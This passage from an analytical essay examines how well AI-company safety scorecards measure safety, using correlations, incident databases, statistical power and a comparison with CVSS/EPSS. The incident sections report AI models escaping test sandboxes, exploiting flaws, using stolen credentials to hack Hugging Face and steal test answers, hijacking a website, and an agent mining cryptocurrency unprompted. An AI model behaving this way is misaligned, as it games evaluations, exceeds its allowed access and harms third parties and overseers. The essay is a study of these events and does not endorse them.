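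Differences in weighting can't explain the December gap either. SaferAI scores Google DeepMind above Meta on only one of its four dimensions, risk treatment (27% to 20%). Even if only that dimension counted, Google DeepMind would be closer to Meta than to OpenAI (38%) or Anthropic (41%). Yet the index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+, the same grade as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and gave Meta's a D+, the same as xAI's, which scored 5% on risk treatment.

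That leaves measurement as the main explanation for December. The reviewers probably judged Google DeepMind's framework more favourably than SaferAI did, or Meta's less favourably. They may also have considered evidence from outside the frameworks. In July 2026, reviewers raised the framework grades of Z.ai and Alibaba slightly because both have dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework.

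Another possible cause is what Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon call a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company affects its scores for particular qualities. A reviewer who admires Google DeepMind's research might read its framework more generously. The Future of Life Institute could test this by having some experts grade only the frameworks, with company names removed.

SaferAI's ranking is also very sensitive to individual scores. A single borderline judgment could decide whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. Under the weights in the July 2025 sheets, each of the two criteria on known risks counts for 5% of the total. Raising a company's score on either one from 25% to 50% would therefore add 1.25 points to its total, which is more than Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

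### Convergent and discriminant validity

Convergent validity is agreement between instruments meant to measure the same construct. Discriminant validity means that an instrument agrees less with measures of different constructs. For example, a thermometer would be suspect if its readings matched the time of day better than they matched other thermometers.

For the five shared companies, the December safety index correlates slightly more strongly with the transparency index (0.80), a measure of openness, than with SaferAI's ratings (0.70), another measure of safety precautions. The safety index's overall grade may therefore partly measure how much a company publishes. This isn't necessarily a fault, because information sharing is one of the index's six domains.

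The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a fuller test in 1959, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and correlate all the measures with one another. Two measures of the same quality should correlate more strongly than measures of different qualities, even those that share a method.

The December 2025 scores allow a small version of this test. Frameworks and openness are each measured in two ways, by a panel's grades and by scores from a detailed checklist. The panel grades come from the safety index, whose information-sharing grade serves as the measure of openness. The checklist scores come from SaferAI for frameworks and from the transparency index for openness. The table shows rank correlations for the five companies, with tied companies sharing a rank.

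| | Frameworks, panel | Openness, panel | Frameworks, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, panel | 0.74 | | |
| Frameworks, checklist | 0.58 | 0.67 | |
| Openness, checklist | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two measures of frameworks correlate at 0.58, and the two measures of openness at 0.67. The highest correlation in the table is 0.87, between the panel's grades for frameworks and the checklist scores for openness, which measure different qualities by different methods. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the highest correlations should be between measures of the same quality.

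With five companies, this could easily be chance. Swapping Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking would raise the 0.58 to 0.87. Still, these scores are no evidence that the scorecards can distinguish a good framework from general openness. They might not, because they all rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes little tends to do badly on everything.

Tests of how models behave would be a more distinct method than a second reading of company documents. The safety index uses some of these tests in its current harms domain, where results can differ quite a bit from the overall ranking. In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in that domain and Meta got a D-, although Meta ranked above both overall. Reviewers also considered real incidents in that domain, including harm to children on Meta's services, so the grades don't reflect model behaviour alone.

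*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that scores how models behave as autonomous agents. Scores differed widely between leading models, and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did worst. If companies with good framework grades also did well on such a tracker, the agreement would be harder to attribute to good paperwork. But a tracker rates models, and a company may have several that behave differently.

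### Shared sources

Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence when they share sources. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain. For its existential safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, adding newer research and companies the list doesn't cover. Some of the institute's benchmarks come from the Stanford centre that helped create the transparency index.

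Sharing evidence saves work and can prevent mistakes, but it also lets one mistake affect several scorecards. Suppose 40% of the variance in each of two scorecards comes from real differences in safety, 30% from errors in evidence they share, and 30% from errors unique to each. The scorecards would correlate at 0.70, with 0.40 coming from real differences in safety and 0.30 from the shared errors.

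Companies' willingness to cooperate may be another shared influence. In the July 2026 safety index, the five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five of nine places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126.

Answering the survey counts directly as only one of 37 indicators, so that credit alone can't explain the whole pattern. Companies that answer also give reviewers more evidence to credit, and companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, favours the last explanation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes him as saying that taking part "shows that they care".

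These explanations are hard to separate in xAI's case. The company stopped answering the survey in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh, but reviewers also criticised it over sexual images of children made with its chatbot, Grok.

Cooperation doesn't decide everything. Anthropic didn't write its own report for the transparency index in 2025 and still scored higher than Google, which did.

A fairer test of agreement would give two teams different evidence. One could grade companies from their public documents, and the other from confidential interviews with staff and outside testers. If both teams ranked the companies similarly, publicity or a shared mistake in the documents would be unlikely to explain the agreement.

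### Conflicts of interest and objections

SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 with its framework, which created a conflict of interest when it rated G42 third of 12. The advice may have made the framework better, or SaferAI may have steered G42 towards features that score well on its rubric. Either or both could be true, and it is impossible to tell which from the score. The safety index and the transparency index don't cover G42, so they can't be used to check its position.

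The transparency index had a different conflict of interest, because one of its authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the team had finalised all scores before then, that he had no further part in the project, and that another author independently reviewed his contributions. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it can't rule out that he was already considering the job when he worked on the scores.

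The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but financially independent reviewers can still be biased. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. These concerns may lower the grades overall, but they affect the ranking only if they make reviewers stricter with some companies, such as those whose leaders dismiss existential risk.

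Mistral, which came last in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. The company argued that because its models can be downloaded, customers can build in the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. This objection is fair for some indicators. For instance, companies score higher if they prevent users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is much harder to prevent once anyone can download it.

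But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's low grades. An open-source company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a framework, but it hasn't. It also has one of the lowest scores in the transparency index, even though developers of open models score higher there on average than developers of closed ones.

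In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" in his own scorecard, AI Lab Watch, and saw it mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the website then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That is a reasonable defence of the numbers as a guide to the evidence on his site, but people often quote a score without looking at the evidence, as they might with Meta's 5%.

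## What the thin incident record can test

No AI company has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that Saeri and colleagues asked about, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. The only outcome data are the years without one, which rule out very high risks but little else.

### How little a quiet period proves

If every company has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of seeing none in n company-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

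p = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if nine companies go two years (18 company-years) without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk per company is about 17%, or 15% without the approximation. A yearly risk of 5% per company would be alarming, but even at that rate there would be a 40% chance that all nine companies got through two years without a catastrophe. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take about 33 years without a catastrophe at any of the nine companies.

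This calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If one shared weakness would cause all nine to fail together, two years without an incident count as only two observations, and the bound rises to 78%.

Lowering the threshold for a catastrophe produces more events but also more disputes about them. California's law on the most capable AI models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed 175 to 180 people, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude may have been involved in the targeting, which Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied. Counting the strike as one event in 18 company-years would raise the upper bound on the annual rate per company from 15% to 24%, and would attribute the event to Anthropic, the company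 with the best grade.

Testing a scorecard is harder still, because it requires a comparison between high-scoring and low-scoring companies. Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the two groups' yearly rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

company-years. The table shows the results when high-scoring companies have half the risk of low-scoring ones.

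| Yearly chance, low-scoring companies | Yearly chance, high-scoring companies | Company-years per group | Years needed with nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | about 1,040 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | 96 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 9 |

For rare events, the first two rows both imply a total of 65 to 70 events, so the number of events matters more than the number of years. An analyst who counts repeated incidents, rather than recording only whether a company had any, would need about 74 incidents to detect a twofold difference. Some incidents are that common, but they are hard to count fairly.

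### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses, largely from news stories and voluntary submissions. AIAAIC, another public collection, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news articles and separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity, so it does not provide an independent count of incidents.

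Severity labels need the same checks as expert scores. Some annotators of the AI Incident Database have separated actual harm from near misses and from problems that could lead to harm later. Making these distinctions takes less judgment than grading how bad a harm was. Raters in the study by Wang and colleagues had a weighted kappa of only 0.09 when grading severity. Before using a database's severity labels as ground truth, an analyst should have two people separately code a sample without knowing the companies' safety grades.

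It is also unclear what counts as one incident and which company it should count against. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. A database might record this as a single incident, the same as one faulty answer. The institute includes suicides linked to Character.AI among Google's incidents, though Google says Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Mistral's only listed incident is a theft in which hackers took 450 repositories of its code and data. That may reflect badly on Mistral's security, but the company was also the victim.

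Uneven media attention can make a safer company look more dangerous. Suppose two companies each cause 100 similar harms, but journalists report 10 at the famous company and 2 at the obscure one. The famous company then appears five times as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best safety grades and are also among the best-known AI developers, so this bias could make good grades appear to go with more harm. Dividing incidents by the number of users would correct for the famous company's size, but not for the extra attention each of its failures gets.

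Analysts can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. If one has 100 incidents, another has 80 and 40 appear in both, the second database contains 40% of the first's entries. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, there are 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total. This assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. When both databases rely on the same newspapers, they share more incidents than this assumption predicts, and the estimate is too low.

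Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) assembled 346 incidents from AIAAC for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the following 20 months. The monthly average rose from 19 to 84. AI probably did cause more harm as more people used it, but a rise of this size could also reflect more reporting or more thorough collection.

### What mandatory reporting has added

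A legal duty to report could make the incident record less dependent on journalists. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe generating evidence for future policy as one of the law's main purposes. They add that California still has to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

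The law's first prominent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some dangerous deception by models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

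No public count of SB 53 reports is available yet. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary for legislators as due on 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the committee responsible said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A low count in January could therefore mean few incidents, a high reporting threshold or poor compliance.

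Even a complete summary may be useless for testing scorecards, because the law calls for anonymised and aggregated information. To compare incidents with safety grades, an analyst needs to know which company had which incident. The state could give the reports confidentially to an independent researcher, who would calculate the correlation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The faster deadline may not produce many more reports. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy research institute IAPS, argues that an event of this severity probably falls below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. It adds that when a report is due, the laws require little more than a summary.

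California may change its approach. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) describes an order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September after alarm over rogue AI incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November. A rule that covered escapes during testing would probably help outcome research more than a shorter deadline would, since those escapes happen more often than catastrophes.

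### Keeping incidents out of the score they test

Suppose a reviewer lowers a company's grade because of an incident, and an analyst later finds that companies with low grades have had more incidents. The correlation is partly built in because the grade already reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict, a problem psychologists call criterion contamination.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index created this problem by adding an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response to its current harms domain. The Future of Life Institute calls the indicator a reality check on companies' publicly disclosed safety behaviour. That is a good reason to include it in a score meant to summarise everything known about a company, but the incidents reviewers read about can no longer provide independent evidence that the score works.

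Leaving out current harms and averaging the other five domains removes some of the contamination and changes one part of the ranking. Overall, xAI scores 0.65, well behind Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87), but without current harms the published grades put it between 0.64 and 0.78, about level with the other two. The current harms domain also covers safety benchmarks, privacy and military use, so incidents aren't the only reason for the change. Incidents can also affect the other five domains, since reviewers who have read about Grok's images may judge xAI's governance more harshly.

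It is better to test grades only against incidents that reviewers could not have known about. The Hugging Face intrusion can be used because it became public in July, after the institute's evidence cutoff of 3 June. OpenAI had the second-best overall grade but a D+ for existential safety, the domain that includes monitoring and controlling models inside the company. The intrusion fits the low domain grade better than the high overall rank. However, it is only one event, and it came to light at a company that runs hacking tests and published what went wrong.

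An incident's value as a test can depend on when reviewers could have learned of it, as well as when it happened. According to Mission Local, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. The hijacking happened before the institute's cutoff, but the reviewers couldn't have used it. It can test whether the grade reflected the company's condition at the time, but not whether the grade predicted later trouble. A lawsuit filed in August over a death that reviewers had read about in May would provide no new test.

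Rubric scores can also bias the incident record. A journalist who has seen that a company received an F may look harder for its failures, and a database editor may be quicker to blame it for an incident. Whoever codes the incidents should therefore work from descriptions without company names where possible.

A published edition's grades remain independent of later incidents only if nobody revises them. The next edition, which takes those incidents into account, comes out about six months later, so nine companies provide only 4.5 company-years of observation per edition. Analysts can keep comparing the old grades with new incidents after that, but the companies will have changed by then.

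### Near misses and other common outcomes

The Hugging Face intrusion harmed another company but fell short of a catastrophe, so it counts as a near miss. In another near miss, Alibaba's firewall caught an agent that had started mining cryptocurrency during training without being told to. KQED also describes a test in April in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system. It did, then went further than asked by finding a way to reach the wider internet.

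Near misses are useful for finding causes. In one, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. A reviewer could check whether a rubric covers each of these steps. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's own testing, so a rubric should also include how quickly a developer would notice that its models were responsible.

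The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate from near misses. If analysts have seen 20 escapes and none led to a catastrophe, then by the rule of three, the chance that an escape leads to one could still be as high as about 15%. At ten escapes a year, the upper bound would be 1.5 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful. Comparing companies by their number of escapes is also unfair while disclosure is voluntary. When KQED's article appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and they had the two best grades. An outside team could instead run the same containment test on every company's models.

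A known-groups comparison starts with cases whose quality is fairly clear. For example, reviewers could apply a governance rubric to five organisations in other industries with good safety records and five that investigators found negligent, using only documents from before the accidents. The probability that a random ranking would place all five good organisations above all five negligent ones is 1 in 252. The reviewers should not recognise the cases, because they would then know the outcomes. Success would show that the rubric can detect large differences, but it might still miss small ones, such as the difference between a C and a C+.

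Frequent harms allow a more direct test. Scores could be used to predict how often, per million conversations, customers' private data leaks or a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in crisis. If scores were unrelated to incident rates, the probability that the four highest-scoring of nine companies would have the four lowest rates is 1 in 126. Even nine companies can therefore provide evidence when each has enough incidents to give a steady rate. But a company that protects data well may control an autonomous model poorly, so each result supports only the part of the rubric that covers that harm.

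Tempest-Walters proposes having a language model score AI recommendations in professions such as medicine and lending, as one did with the rheumatology treatment plans, and later comparing the scores with outcomes, for example whether borrowers repaid their loans. The method requires written policies, an identifiable body of evidence and accountable professionals who can overrule the AI. Nobody has yet made that comparison. It would cover routine mistakes rather than disasters, but it would not depend on failures that reach the news.

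Tempest-Walters also points out that researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after a US programme had standardised tests across more than 500 laboratories. AI incident counts may need standardising too. If one company counts every blocked attack and another counts only successful ones, collecting more data from both won't make their counts comparable.

Finally, reviewers can register forecasts on the day they submit their grades, specifying what counts as each outcome, the deadline and who will decide. If the forecast events happen 30% of the time at low-scoring companies and 10% of the time at high-scoring ones, an analyst would need about 118 forecasts to detect the difference reliably, or roughly 13 per company. Forecasts about the same company are related, so the real number would be higher. Such a test is still achievable within a year or two, unlike one based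 on catastrophes.

### A test on later products

RiskLens comes closer than most projects to testing a risk assessment method over time, although it doesn't measure harm. It suggests past incidents that might be relevant to a new AI product. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, describe 9,688 products and 346 incidents by eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. GPT-4o also rated how relevant the incident was to the product in each of 50,000 pairs. RiskLens learned from these ratings how much weight to give each shared feature and similar wording.

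The researchers then tried RiskLens on 150 products added to their data between November 2024 and June 2026, after the training data ended. For each product, RiskLens suggested one incident, and so did a simpler method that only compared wording. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens suggestion for 128 products (85.3%), almost the same as its share of comparisons on products from the original period (86.2%).

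This shows that the method kept working as products changed, with the share classed as autonomous agents, for example, rising from 1% to 18%. It doesn't show that any of the 150 products went on to cause the suggested harm. GPT-4o also supplied the relevance ratings for training and then judged the results, so RiskLens may have won partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences. One of the researchers judged 50 of the earlier comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them (kappa 0.71), but that researcher was on the team and so wasn't an independent judge.

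Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this human check gives only partial validation. The other limitations they list are the uneven coverage of AIAAIC and of the website that supplied the products, possible errors in the features GPT-4o assigned, and having run only one test on later data. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk assessment plans more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no control group or independent raters, so the higher ratings may have come from spending more time on the plans.

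An outcome test would involve saving the suggestions from RiskLens and the simpler method for every new product, waiting two years, and checking whether RiskLens's matched real incidents more often. If 1% of the researchers' 755 later products appeared in an incident database, there would be only seven or eight cases to check.

### When an expert rubric met outcome data

Software security had a similar rubric, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for years before anyone could test it on a large scale. CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data an attack could expose, and a formula turns the answers into a score. A score of 7 or more counts as high or critical. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains CVSS, and many organisations use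 the scores to decide what to repair first.

People don't apply the CVSS rubric very consistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues (2024) asked 196 users to score common types of flaw, and the users disagreed on some of the questions. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again later, 68% gave severity ratings different from their first ones. This kind of study needs no outcome data, so a publisher of AI risk scores could run one now.

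In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether CVSS scores predict which software flaws attackers exploit. They compared exploited flaws with similar unexploited ones. They concluded that fixing flaws because of a high score was no better than choosing at random, but that knowing criminals were selling an attack for a flaw was much more informative.

FIRST also maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on past attacks, with inputs such as whether someone has published working attack code. FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 flaws. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them over 30 days in October 2023.

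| Repair rule | Flaws to repair | Share of these that attackers exploited | Share of all exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 4.0% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 65% | 63% |

CVSS did better than chance here, since attackers exploited 4.0% of the flaws with high scores and 1.2% of the rest. But a security team following the CVSS rule would have to repair more than half of all flaws, and 96% of those repairs would be to flaws that nobody exploited that month. The EPSS rule missed more of the exploited flaws but required less than a twentieth of the repairs.

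The comparison is a little unfair as a test of CVSS, because FIRST says that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A flaw that would be disastrous if exploited should therefore score high even if it rarely attracts attackers. It is a mistake to set priorities by severity alone, and a similar mistake to treat a company's safety grade as the probability that its products will cause harm.

The attack data behind EPSS are incomplete because the security companies that supply them mostly see attacks that their sensors can already recognise. A quiet, targeted attack may never be recorded. A score based on such data can therefore reflect how easily attacks are detected as well as how often they happen. Any model trained on AI incident databases would have the same bias.

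The approach could work for frequent AI failures, such as methods of getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Researchers could collect thousands of these methods, have experts score them, and see which ones criminals used over the next month. It can't work for catastrophes, because there have been no AI catastrophes and there are only a handful of leading AI companies, whereas EPSS had 3,852 exploited flaws to learn from in a single month. Scores that predict ordinary attacks also might not predict loss of control of a model, because the causes may be different.

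CVSS scores come with the answers to the questions behind them, so researchers could find out which answers predicted attacks and include those in EPSS. SaferAI publishes its score for every criterion, which would allow the same analysis if enough outcomes accumulate. Researchers could not use the AI Safety Index's domain grades to work out which of its 37 indicators predicted outcomes.
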